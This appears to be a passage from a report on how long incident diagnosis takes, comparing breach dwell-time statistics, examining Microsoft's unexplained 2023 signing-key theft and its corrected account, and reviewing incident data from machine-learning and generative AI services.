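These results are now dated. The models had only a short description and could not search the logs or test a hypothesis, which is most of what an engineer does during diagnosis. Similar wording is also a weak test of whether a root cause is correct, since an answer can share most of its words with the correct one but name the wrong component. None of the scores measured how much time the models saved.

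AI agents can now collect the evidence themselves. One operator, the security company Bridewell, reports in *Reducing MTTR with Generative AI* that its MTTR fell from 29 minutes to under nine. Bridewell says an analyst investigating a hijacked account may spend most of the time gathering evidence, such as sign-in logs, mailbox rules and group memberships, rather than analyzing it. Agents speed up the gathering. The fall of more than two-thirds is far larger than the 10% in the simulations, and chance would seldom produce a fall that large with about a hundred cases in each group.

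The same ratio won't hold for every outage. Unlike an analyst investigating a hijacked account, Cloudflare's engineers did not know in advance roughly where the evidence would be. An agent that read every log at once might have noticed the five-minute cycle sooner, but it would still have had to test an old copy of the file before anyone could safely send that copy to the whole network.

The Teams study gives a rough idea of where faster diagnosis would help. If AI had made every complex cause obvious, it would have removed the main source of delay in about 7% of the incidents, plus an unknown share of the unclear ones. The 30% in which engineers lost time after finding the cause needed better instructions and faster deployment. Agents may help with those too, but that would shorten the time to mitigate, not the time to diagnose.

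## Why one breach report says 14 days and another 247

Several security companies publish annual figures on how long breaches last, and two of the best-known figures for 2026 differ by a factor of nearly 18. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, an incident response company owned by Google, gives 14 days. IBM's annual study of breach costs gives 247 days, according to SecureWorld's article about the study, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Neither figure is a suitable benchmark for explaining an AI failure.

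### What each organisation counted

Mandiant's 14 days is a median dwell time, the time from an intruder's first access to detection. It comes from the company's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. Its staff spent more than 500,000 hours on those investigations.

The Ponemon Institute conducts IBM's study by interviewing people at organisations that suffered a breach. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). Its figure of 247 days is a mean, made up of 183 days to identify the breach and 64 to contain it.

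A third dataset helps to explain the difference. The American law firm BakerHostetler guides clients through breaches and publishes statistics on these cases. Its *2026 Data Security Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 1,250 incidents from 2025 and, unusually, gives both medians and means.

| | Mandiant | IBM | BakerHostetler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data come from | Its own investigations | Interviews at breached organisations | Its clients' incidents |
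| Start of breach to discovery | Median 14 days | Mean 183 days | Median 3 days, mean 29 |
| Discovery to containment | Not given | Mean 64 days | Median 0 days, mean 3 |
| Forensic investigation | Not given | Not given | Median 23 days, mean 31 |

### Where the other 233 days come from

Containment accounts for 64 of the 233 days between the two headline figures. Without it, IBM's 183 days still compares with Mandiant's 14.

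Much of the remaining gap may come from comparing a mean with a median. As with outages, a few very long cases raise the mean and barely affect the median. In BakerHostetler's cases, the mean time to discovery was nearly ten times the median. If Mandiant's cases were equally skewed, their mean would be about 135 days. Mandiant's true ratio is probably different, so this is only a rough estimate.

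But BakerHostetler's mean is 29 days and IBM's is 183, although both cover roughly the same stage. The rest of the difference must come from which breaches each organisation counted and how it dated them.

Ransomware may explain some of the difference. Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files or steal data and demand payment, so they have to reveal themselves. Mandiant found that the attacker was the one who told the victim in 44% of ransomware cases, against 14% of all cases. Attacks that don't need to be announced go undetected for longer. In BakerHostetler's 2024 cases, victims of fraudulent money transfers took a median of 18 days to discover the fraud after the thief first got into an account, compared with three days for incidents in general. Mandiant's median dwell time was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who typically take remote jobs at foreign companies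 under false identities. A sample with a lot of ransomware will therefore have a short dwell time, however skilled the defenders are.

This explains differences among Mandiant's cases better than it explains IBM's figure. According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), breaches that the attacker disclosed still took an average of 183 days to identify, slightly longer than the 172 days for breaches that the victim's own security team found. Some attackers may have waited months before revealing a theft. IBM's averages also vary surprisingly little by cause, from 162 to 196 days. Denial-of-service attacks averaged 178 days, even though they flood a service until it stops working, which people normally notice at once. The interviewees may have been reporting how long it took to identify a data theft that accompanied the flood, but it is hard to be confident that they all meant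 the same thing by "identify".

The 2025 edition of IBM's study included only breaches with 2,960 to 113,620 compromised records. The study also counts accidents. FM Magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* reports that human error caused 23% of the breaches in the 2026 edition and IT failures another 22%. Many of these involve no intruder, so they have no dwell time in Mandiant's sense. But they don't explain IBM's high mean, because breaches caused by insider error or system error took less time than average in the 2025 edition.

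Incident responders also have a selection problem, because they see only the cases that clients bring to them. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) describes more than 750 major incidents, all of which had escalated until the client's security team called for help. Surveys can produce very short detection times if they ask about less serious events. Roddie and Williams's *2023 Survey* (2023) for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that organisations detected 76% of incidents within 24 hours of compromise. A company that catches an intruder on the first day may lose no data, and IBM would then not count the incident as a breach.

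Mandiant's figures are probably more accurate than IBM's for the cases they cover, because investigators look for evidence of when the intruder entered. IBM warns that its sampling was not scientific and that readers cannot apply margins of error to the results.

### Why both figures rose

IBM's figure has changed slowly over ten editions.

| Edition | Days to identify | Days to contain | Total |
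|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 191 | 66 | 257 |
| 2018 | 197 | 69 | 266 |
| 2019 | 206 | 73 | 279 |
| 2020 | 207 | 73 | 280 |
| 2021 | 212 | 75 | 287 |
| 2022 | 207 | 70 | 277 |
| 2023 | 204 | 73 | 277 |
| 2024 | 194 | 64 | 258 |
| 2025 | 181 | 60 | 241 |
| 2026 | 183 | 64 | 247 |

The latest rise is six days, four of them in containment. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) attributes the higher cost of breaches to faster, AI-driven attacks, and IBM (2026) classed one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled. Faster attacks explain the higher cost better than the extra days, because an attacker who works faster does more damage before anyone can respond but should also finish, and often be discovered, sooner.

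The rise may be due to chance, because IBM studies a different set of organisations each year. If the total time for individual breaches had a standard deviation of 100 days, the difference between the means of two random samples of 600 would have a standard deviation of about six days. A six-day change would then be unremarkable, even if the true average had stayed the same.

Mandiant's median rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes mainly to the number of espionage and North Korean IT worker cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups it observed in 2025, up from 8% the year before. A change in the mix can raise the median even if defenders detect every type of intrusion as fast as before. Kutscher (2026), a Mandiant vice president, says in the summary *M-Trends 2026* that the rise likely reflects growing sophistication, especially in evading defences. Both explanations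 could be right, but only Kutscher's implies that intruders have become harder to catch.

Dwell time can also rise because detection improves. When a company inspects its routers for the first time and finds an intruder who has been there for a year, it adds a very long case to the statistics. If it had never looked, the case would not have counted and the median would have been lower.

The two companies also differ on how much AI mattered. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and says most successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. Neither dataset includes incidents after February 2026, so both are already somewhat dated as guides to AI-assisted attacks.

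### Dwell time stops when the investigation starts

Dwell time measures how long a breach goes unnoticed, so even a perfect measurement of it would not be a benchmark for diagnosis. Suppose an intruder reads a clinic's patient records for 300 days before a nurse notices something odd, and investigators take another week to find out how the intruder got in. The dwell time is 300 days, but the diagnosis took seven. At another clinic, ransomware locks the computers an hour after the break-in, so the dwell time is one hour, but nobody ever learns how the attacker got in.

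BakerHostetler's yearly medians for all incidents show the two durations moving separately.

| Year of incidents | Days from start to discovery | Days to complete forensic investigation | Days from discovery to notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9 | 28 | 33 |
| 2019 | 12 | 34 | 38 |
| 2020 | 12 | 36 | 66 |
| 2021 | 13 | 30 | 59 |
| 2022 | 3 | 24 | 67 |
| 2023 | 2 | 33 | 60 |
| 2024 | 3 | 26 | 63 |
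| 2025 | 3 | 23 | 59 |

Between 2021 and 2023, the median time clients took to discover an incident fell from 13 days to two, while the median investigation lengthened from 30 days to 33. An AI developer could similarly detect a faulty chatbot release within minutes, through user complaints, and still need months to explain the chatbot's behaviour.

### Containment and forensic investigation

IBM's figure of 64 days to contain a breach is a little more relevant because it starts at identification, but responders can often cut off an intruder without knowing how the intruder got in. IBM's definition is also broad, since its announcement of the 2025 edition described the total time as including the restoration of services. That may explain much of the difference from BakerHostetler, whose clients took a mean of three days to contain an incident and a median of zero, meaning that at least half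 did so on the day of discovery.

BakerHostetler advises clients to investigate state-backed espionage before containing it, the reverse of the usual order, because responders need to find every foothold and remove them all at about the same time. If they remove only some, the intruder learns of the investigation and may steal a large amount of data or break important systems. The firm expects the forensic work to take two months or longer, more than double the usual time for ransomware.

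Of these figures, the time to complete a forensic investigation is the closest to a diagnosis time. In 2025 the median was 23 days and the mean was 31. For network intrusions alone, the mean was 28 days, compared with 36 in 2022, which was already down from 41 (BakerHostetler, 2023). These times seem to be counted from when the client engages forensic investigators, so the time since discovery may be longer. BakerHostetler's *DSIR* (2025) attributes the falling cost of investigations to software that records activity on individual machines, systems that gather logs in one place, and competition among a growing number of forensic firms. The first two should also help investigators work faster.

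Some investigations end without finding the cause. BakerHostetler's clients never learned the root cause of 34% of network intrusions in 2025, or of 19% of incidents overall. The firm's standard for a root cause is fairly low, usually just the way in, such as a phishing email or an unpatched vulnerability, rather than the full mechanism that an outage postmortem would describe. Some clients may have stopped paying for the investigation once they knew whose data had been stolen, so some of the unknown causes may have been possible to find.

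If 34% of network intrusions are never explained, investigators with unlimited time would still find a cause for only 66%. The 90th percentile of time to diagnosis is a sensible starting point for an outage deadline, but it does not exist for network intrusions because fewer than 90% would ever be diagnosed.

Across all incidents, half of the investigations were complete by day 23. If the two statistics cover the same cases, between 31% and 50% of incidents had a completed investigation and a known cause by then, depending on how many of the unexplained 19% were in the faster half. Investigators may have known the cause of other incidents before they finished, but the firm does not publish when they first knew it, and neither does Mandiant or IBM.

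### 393 days of intrusion and 90 days of logs

Dwell time affects diagnosis indirectly, because evidence disappears before anyone detects the intrusion. Mandiant's example is BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that lets an intruder return at will) that attackers install on equipment such as routers, where security software usually cannot run. Dwell time in BRICKSTORM cases averaged 393 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days.

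If a company keeps logs for 90 days and discovers an intruder on day 393 of an intrusion that began on day 0, its oldest logs are from day 303, even if it stops deleting them immediately. It has no logs for the first 303 days, which make up 77% of the intrusion and include the entry itself. If the company takes another week to stop the automatic deletion, it loses seven more days of logs.

| Dwell time | Example | Days with logs | Days without logs |
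|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Mandiant's overall median | 14 | 0 |
| 122 days | Mandiant's median for espionage | 90 | 32 |
| 183 days | IBM's mean time to identify | 90 | 93 |
| 393 days | Mandiant's average for BRICKSTORM | 90 | 303 |

The median espionage case lasted 122 days, so about half lasted at least that long. In those cases, a company that kept logs for 90 days would have had no record of the first month or more.

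Investigators can look for traces elsewhere, but Kutscher explains that network devices have little storage and that malware like BRICKSTORM can run entirely in memory, which leaves few traces. Some intruders also delete logs or disguise when they altered a file. A victim that cannot establish what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and announce it. Mandiant recommends sending logs to central storage as they are written, so that an intruder on one machine cannot erase them, and keeping them for much longer than 90 days. Keeping logs long enough to cover the average BRICKSTORM case would take more than four times as much storage as keeping them for 90 days, and some cases would still have begun before the oldest remaining log.

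In its report on 2016 incidents, quoted in Digital Guardian's *New report on security incidents finds*, BakerHostetler observed that faster detection usually brings more certainty about what happened because better forensic data is available. At that time, 18% of the network attacks the firm handled had gone unnoticed for more than six months.

Deleted logs probably don't account for all of the unexplained intrusions in 2025. The network intrusions in BakerHostetler's data took a mean of 22 days to discover, so at most 24% of them can have gone undiscovered for 90 days or longer. A larger share would have pushed the mean above 22 days even if all the others had been discovered immediately. The real share is probably much smaller. Yet 34% had no known cause, so at least a tenth of all the intrusions were discovered within 90 days and still went unexplained. This calculation relies on the recorded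 start dates, which may be too late where old logs were missing. Still, some victims probably never had the necessary logs. Troutman Pepper (2024), another law firm, describes the lack of a comprehensive set of logs as a particular obstacle in forensic investigations.

An AI developer that keeps its models' conversation logs for only a few weeks would face the same limit. If a harmful pattern began six months before anyone complained, the developer might be able to reproduce the behaviour but not determine when it started or how many people it affected.

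### Breaches that nobody detected

All three datasets have gaps that make investigations look easier or harder than they are. Companies that handle an intrusion themselves do not appear in Mandiant's data. IBM leaves out the largest breaches, which may be among the hardest to investigate. BakerHostetler began analysing its 2025 cases that December and published in March, so its averages may omit some slow investigations from the autumn that were still unfinished.

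The most serious gap in breach records, as in outage records, is the cases nobody noticed. These probably include many of the longest intrusions, so published dwell times are too low, by an amount nobody can calculate from the recorded cases.

Leaving out breaches that are never detected could make the reported median much too low. If 50 breaches went undetected for good for every 100 that companies detected, the median of all 150 would be roughly the 75th-shortest detected breach. The reported median would be at the 33rd percentile of all breaches. If more than 100 went undetected for every 100 detected, the typical breach would never be discovered and the median would not exist.

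## Microsoft's stolen signing key, unexplained after nine months

In May and June 2023, intruders read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The mailboxes were on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. About eleven days after a customer reported the problem, Microsoft knew that the intruders were getting in with one of its own cryptographic keys. Nine months later, it still did not know how they had stolen the key.

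The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, set up in 2022, brought together government officials and industry security specialists to review major incidents. It consulted 20 organisations for this review, and Microsoft cooperated fully. Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558, and several of the Board's sources link them to the Chinese state. They got into email accounts at 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts.

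| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2023 | Intruders first open mailboxes, as far as Microsoft can tell |
| 15 June | The US State Department notices unusual access to its email |
| 16 June | The State Department contacts Microsoft |
| 24 June | Microsoft revokes the stolen key |
| 26 June | Microsoft discovers that the intruders are using forged tokens |
| 27 June | Microsoft is highly confident that they forged the tokens with a stolen key |
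| 6 September | Microsoft publishes an explanation of the theft |
| November | Microsoft tells the Board that the explanation was inaccurate |
| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft corrects it in public |
| 20 March 2024 | The Board completes its report |

### How the intruders got into the mailboxes

When someone signs in to an email account, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The mail system checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can make valid tokens without knowing a password.

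The State Department noticed the intrusion because its analysts had written their own alarm, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The alarm used a mailbox-access log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. It had been wrong before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the analysts investigated. Dwell time was about a month if the intrusion began on 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days.

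Microsoft first assumed an ordinary cause, such as stolen passwords or compromised devices. Its president, Brad Smith, gave Congress a slightly different account in June 2024, in the hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025). He recalled that the company initially suspected a stolen key belonging to the State Department or another part of the government, and that it took between a few days and more than a week to conclude that the problem was broader.

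The early theory wasted other investigators' time. On Microsoft's initial advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected that the intruders were stealing tokens from victims' devices, particularly those running Apple's iOS. It spent two days collecting as many devices as it could, but this produced no results. Microsoft was more guarded with CISA, the US cyber defence agency. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the company delayed contacting CISA and was reluctant to share data until it was more certain of the cause.

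On 26 June, Microsoft found that its identity system had not issued the intruders' tokens. The tokens were signed with a 2016 key that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, not government or company accounts. By the end of the next day, Microsoft's engineers were highly confident that the intruders had stolen the key and forged the tokens.

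Later evidence supported this. After the revocation, Microsoft's identity system no longer used the key, so any further use of it had to be malicious. Microsoft watched the intruders try and fail to make new tokens, then turn to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. It also obtained the malware they had used to sign tokens. Microsoft had removed the suspected cause and seen the effect stop, as Cloudflare's engineers had when they restored the old file.

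The Board's dates seem out of order, since they put the key's revocation two days before the discovery of the forgery. Microsoft may have revoked the key as a precaution before it understood how the intruders were using it, in which case mitigation came before diagnosis. Or one of the dates may be slightly wrong.

Microsoft also learned why a consumer key could open government mailboxes. *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the fault to 2018, when the company began publishing its consumer and enterprise keys in one shared list. The software library that verified signatures did not check which type of account a key was for. In 2022, the developers of the mail system started using that list and wrongly assumed that the library made this check, a discrete fault that Microsoft then fixed.

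The old key was still valid partly because Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to its manual replacement process. It also had no alarm to warn anyone that a key was getting old.

### 46 hypotheses about the theft

None of this explained how the intruders had obtained the key. Microsoft's investigators came up with 46 hypotheses, some of them far-fetched. In one, the intruders had a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In another, an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it.

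Microsoft assigned teams to each hypothesis and asked them to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it happened today. This is sensible because a team can block a method of theft and set up detection for it without knowing whether the thief used it. Doing this for every hypothesis would make Microsoft's keys much safer even if nobody ever explained the theft, though it would not protect them from a method nobody had thought of.

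Proving how the key was stolen was much harder than working out how the tokens were forged. The intruders were still forging tokens in June 2023, so investigators could watch them and see how they reacted when the key stopped working. The theft could have happened at any time between 2016 and the spring of 2023. Reproducing it could not prove how it happened either, because showing that a thief could have copied the key in a certain way does not show that the intruders used that method.

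Microsoft therefore needed records from the time of the theft, but it did not have them and blamed its log retention policies. Victims of long intrusions often face the problem of missing logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. For a key created in 2016 and revoked in 2023, that would be about nine years.

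The victims also lacked records. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had accessed its data on 21 June, but logs it provided later showed access on 6 June. The department could not fully investigate the earlier activity itself because Microsoft had not collected the detailed logs for customers without the premium licence.

The best lead was an earlier intrusion, between April and August 2021, when Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network using the account of an engineer whose company Microsoft had recently acquired. The group looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft believes the group probably obtained the key as a result of this intrusion, mainly because it is the only other time the group is known to have entered its network. That is a reasonable guess, but Microsoft has no direct evidence linking the two incidents, and the group may have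 broken in another time without being noticed.

### The crash dump that nobody had found

In July 2023, Microsoft said it was still investigating how the intruders had acquired the key, as reported in TechTarget's *Microsoft still investigating stolen MSA key from email attacks*. On 6 September it published an explanation and said its technical investigation had concluded.

According to this post, the system that signed consumer tokens crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of what a program was doing when it failed. The dump should have left out the key, but a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, caused the key to be included. Staff then moved the dump from an isolated network to the corporate network for debugging, and the intruders reached it through the engineer's account.

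Six months later, Microsoft added a correction to the top of the post that changed most of the steps.

| Step | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The crash dump contained the key | Stated as a finding | Microsoft has found no such dump |
| Effect of the race condition | It let the key into the dump | It affected only whether a dump could leave the secure environment |
| Staff moved the dump to the corporate network | Stated as a finding, in line with standard practice | Nothing prohibited this at the time, so it could have happened |
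| The intruders took the key from there | "Most probable", with no logs to prove it | Still the leading hypothesis, but without the crash dump |

In the September post, Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called the crash dump the most probable mechanism. But this caveat covered only the last step. Microsoft presented the key's presence in the dump as a finding and marked three failures in the story as corrected, which made the rest look certain.

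Many readers took it that way. The Stack quoted Jake Williams, a former US National Security Agency employee, who called the post "top notch" and said it had set a new standard for transparency. The next day, Nodar (2023), in *How a Chinese threat actor got a Microsoft signing key*, summed up the answer as "it came from the crash dump". Paganini (2023) was just as definite in the headline *Chinese cyberspies obtained Microsoft signing key from Windows crash dump*.

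Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that it had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, but it had not decided when to publish a correction. When the Board asked again, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. On 5 March 2024 it said it intended to publish an update soon, and it did so a week later, 188 days after publishing the inaccurate version.

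### Whether the mistake mattered

Early in the review, Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". Smith told Congress that, according to his team, the theory about the cause had changed, but not in a way that gave customers anything useful to act on. In its March correction, Microsoft said that the advice to customers and the known impact were unchanged. But Smith also said that the delay was the part of the Board's report that had surprised him most, that he had questioned his staff about it, and that Microsoft should have updated the post again.

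The Board has the better argument, though Microsoft's has some force. The stolen key no longer worked, and customers could not have searched Microsoft's network for the route the thief had taken. But customers also have to decide how far to trust Microsoft with their data, and the Board argued that they lacked essential facts for that decision. A company that doesn't know how someone stole a key can't be sure that it has closed the route or that the thief took nothing else. Yet the September post gave customers reason to think that Microsoft had closed the route.

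The two accounts also seem to differ on how likely the original theory is. The Board says Microsoft came to regard the crash dump as no more probable than other explanations. But in its correction, Microsoft kept a broader version of the theory as its leading hypothesis, in which staff mistakes let the key out of the secure environment and the intruders found it through the engineer's account. Both could be right, because the key might have left in some form other than a crash dump.

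Little new information seems to have become public since then. At the June 2024 hearing, Representative Bennie Thompson said that nobody yet knew how the intruders had obtained the key, and Smith offered no new explanation. An undated BTW Media article, written after the Board's report, also describes how they obtained it as unknown. At one point Smith spoke as if the intruders had acquired the key in 2021 and stored it until they were ready to use it. That may well be true, but the 2021 date was still part of the hypothesis.

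### Reporting part of a diagnosis

As with Cloudflare's outage, how long the diagnosis took depends on what counts as a diagnosis. BakerHostetler, whose statistics usually treat how intruders got in as the root cause, might list this intrusion as explained after about eleven days. A stricter dataset would list it as unexplained, because Microsoft never established how the intruders had stolen the key. Recording the two answers separately, each with its own date, would avoid the problem.

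The same approach would have improved the September post. Microsoft could have written that the intruders forged tokens with a key from 2016, that it did not know how they got the key, and that its leading hypothesis involved a crash dump, although it had not found one containing the key. This would have been less satisfying to read, but it would not have needed correcting in March. An AI developer could similarly report which release of a model caused the harmful answers and admit that it does not yet know what in the training produced them.

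It is safer to mark each step as established, inferred or merely possible, and to name the missing evidence, because a single "probably" is not enough, as the headlines about the crash dump showed. Labels also make it easier to share a theory early. A report due three days after the State Department's call would probably have given stolen credentials or compromised devices as the cause. If it had labeled that reasonable theory as unconfirmed, the British investigators might still have collected the devices, but they would have had more reason to pursue other explanations at the same time.

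The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies say early what they do not know and promptly correct significant errors in their public statements. A company can correct an error before it has a better explanation. In November 2023, Microsoft had no other explanation to replace the crash dump story, but it already knew that it had not found the dump and could have said so publicly.

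## Incident records from machine-learning services at Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft engineers have also analysed incidents in services built on machine learning, which are closer to the problems an AI developer faces than a crashed proxy or a stolen key. In Microsoft's records, incidents in generative AI services took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as incidents in other cloud services. The records are only weak evidence that AI failures are harder to diagnose, and they contain almost nothing about faults in what a model has learned.

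### Fifteen years of outages in one Google pipeline

Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, drew on almost 15 years of experience at Google to examine outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Such a pipeline keeps a model up to date through a chain of programs that read and clean new data, train the model on it, test the result and send it to the machines that make predictions. Papasian and Underwood concluded that most of the outages had less to do with machine learning than with the difficulty of making many machines work together.

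Two later accounts of the talk give slightly different figures. According to *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), lecture notes for a Stanford course, the two engineers reviewed 96 failures and found that 60 had causes not directly related to machine learning. That leaves 36, or 37.5%. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30% and the share "inherent to distributed systems" at 40%. Both accounts could be right if about seven outages involved machine learning only incidentally. Either way, roughly a third of the outages were specific to machine learning. Many of the others would be familiar to any SRE team, such as scheduling errors or incorrect joins of data from several sources.

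Even that third includes failures that were not learned. The Stanford notes class some discrete faults as specific to machine learning, such as when engineers change the training programs but fail to copy the change correctly to the programs making predictions. They also warn that when a dashboard seems to show the outside world changing, the cause is often an internal error, such as a data bug or the wrong version of the model. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, similarly said that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, faulty settings or a lack of computing resources. An investigator whose model is getting worse should therefore probably check the ordinary software around it first. It may be unclear whose job that is, since Underwood called it an unsolved question whether the model's developers or the SRE team should handle such problems.

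Machine learning may have caused a larger share of all failures than of recorded ones. Underwood noted in *ML Outage Fable* (2021) that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is often the first to detect an incident. Slow declines in quality may never have been recorded. The talk also predates today's chatbots, and the Stanford notes include a prediction that the machine-learning share would grow as the surrounding tools matured. The talk is now useful mainly as history, and a regulator can't learn from a count of causes how long engineers took to find them.

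### Microsoft's comparison with its other cloud services

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* examines incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from these services and the same number from other Microsoft cloud services.

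| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Share of incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents that people reported | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |

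Dividing 1.12 by 0.65 gives a ratio of about 1.7. The paper says 1.83 at one point, which doesn't match its own averages.

Nobody outside Microsoft can turn these units into hours, because company policy led the researchers to publish scaled numbers without disclosing the size of a unit. If a unit is an hour, the averages are 67 minutes and 39 minutes, and AI incidents lasted 28 minutes longer. If it is a day, the averages are about 27 hours and 16 hours, and the difference is 11 hours. The ratio is the same either way, provided that the researchers divided every duration by the same number. But a regulator can't judge from the ratio alone whether 72 hours is a reasonable deadline.

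The text also doesn't specify whether times are measured from an incident's onset or from its detection. The difference matters more for the AI services, where people had to notice more than a third of the incidents themselves.

### Why the AI incidents lasted longer

Limited monitoring probably explains part of the difference. An automatic alarm often comes with diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide. In one example from the study, an alarm about failed requests included an error message about an application's expired secret keys, so the engineers could see the cause immediately. Customer complaints rarely include that kind of detail. Teams had to reassign 14.3% of the AI incidents reported by people, compared with 9.3% of those reported by monitors.

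As a rough calculation, suppose that incidents reported by people take twice as long to mitigate as those reported by monitors. If other Microsoft services had the AI services' share of human reports, their average mitigation time would rise from 0.65 units to 0.79, which is about 30% of the gap between them and the AI services. The difference in human reports would explain the whole gap only if incidents reported by people took nearly six times as long. That seems unlikely, and the researchers found that AI incidents took longer even among incidents detected in the same way.

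Many of the AI services were also very new. Microsoft still had 45.9% of them in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones designed for other kinds of service. Engineers had fewer quick remedies for AI incidents. They ended 22.4% of them with improvised fixes, compared with 54.7% of incidents in the other services. The AI services more often needed changes to code, settings or infrastructure, and adding computing capacity can take a long time. But AI incidents took longer than others even when engineers used the same type of fix.

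The researchers think difficult diagnosis was another reason. When a model produces strange output, the cause could be a faulty processor, a wrong setting, a code bug or a customer's mistake, and engineers may not be able to tell which from the output alone. This is plausible, but the researchers did not publish a separate time for diagnosis, so we can't tell how much of the gap it explains. Engineers may have known the cause and spent the time on the repair, as with the severe incidents in Microsoft Teams, where a complex cause was rarely the main delay.

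Many incidents also ended without a repair of the underlying fault, so their times are weak evidence about diagnosis. Among the severe AI incidents, 19.7% ended when the service recovered by itself. Another 22.4% ended with improvised fixes, where engineers dealt with the symptoms first and did not always know the cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but a code change ended only 7.6%.

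The overall average of 1.12 units also partly reflects how long low-priority work waits, because most of the AI incidents were minor. This can't be the whole explanation either, since AI incidents took longer at every level of severity. The comparison shows at most that something about these services slowed engineers down before March 2024. Microsoft may have closed some of the gap since then by moving services out of preview and giving them better monitors.

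### 156 severe incidents in three months

A more recent study does give times in hours. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform for inference, which means running trained models, in this case language models, to answer customers' requests. Automated systems detected 115 of the incidents (74%) before any customer reported them. The earlier study found a lower rate for AI services, 62%, but it included minor incidents, so it isn't clear that detection had improved.

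| Cause | Incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 (60%) | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Faulty machines, misconfigured deployment templates |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Missing or incorrect request headers |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Problems during a release, badly set alarms |

The inference engine is the software that loads a model and runs customers' requests through it. Its failures mostly involved time and capacity. For example, some long requests failed because the customer-facing software timed out before the machines behind it finished the work. Engineers solved this without having to examine anything the model had learned. They kept the connection active, partly by sending the answer in pieces as the model produced it. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.01%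 in May.

The researchers classified each incident under one cause. If several had contributed, they chose the one that came first in the incident summary, so the table does not show which incidents needed two faults at once.

A later version in *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, charts the time to mitigate for each month, measured from onset.

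| Time to mitigate | April 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 8 hours | 7 hours | 6 hours |
| 75th percentile | 32 hours | 49 hours | 12 hours |

The paper's description of these times as "up to 49 hours" understates them, because 49 hours is the 75th percentile for May. About a quarter of that month's incidents lasted at least that long, and some may have lasted much longer.

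Chance may account for much of the May rise and June fall in the 75th percentile. If the incidents were spread evenly, each month had about 52. In a random sample of that size, the measured 75th percentile could easily fall anywhere between the true 63rd and 87th percentiles, which is a wide range when durations are skewed. The median barely moved, even though the platform's workload grew by 27% from April to June.

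The long times do not show that diagnosis was slow, either. In 75 of the 156 incidents (48%), the fault was temporary or repaired itself and engineers changed nothing, but somebody still had to confirm that no action was needed. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the long times in part to these cases and to hotfixes, which are urgent changes to code or settings. Some incidents may therefore have been recorded as lasting hours mainly because nobody had checked that the service was healthy again. The researchers define a separate time from detection to diagnosis and mention analysing it, but give no figures.

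### Investigation times on public status pages

The closest measure of diagnosis time for AI services comes from the status pages where companies announce outages. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers every incident report that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published up to August 2024. The reports use standard labels such as "investigating", "identified", "monitoring" and "resolved", and the time between labels shows roughly how long each stage took.

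| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| From starting to investigate to identifying the problem | 0.84 hours |
| From identifying the problem to releasing a fix | 1.40 hours |
| From releasing a fix to confirming that it worked | 1.58 hours |

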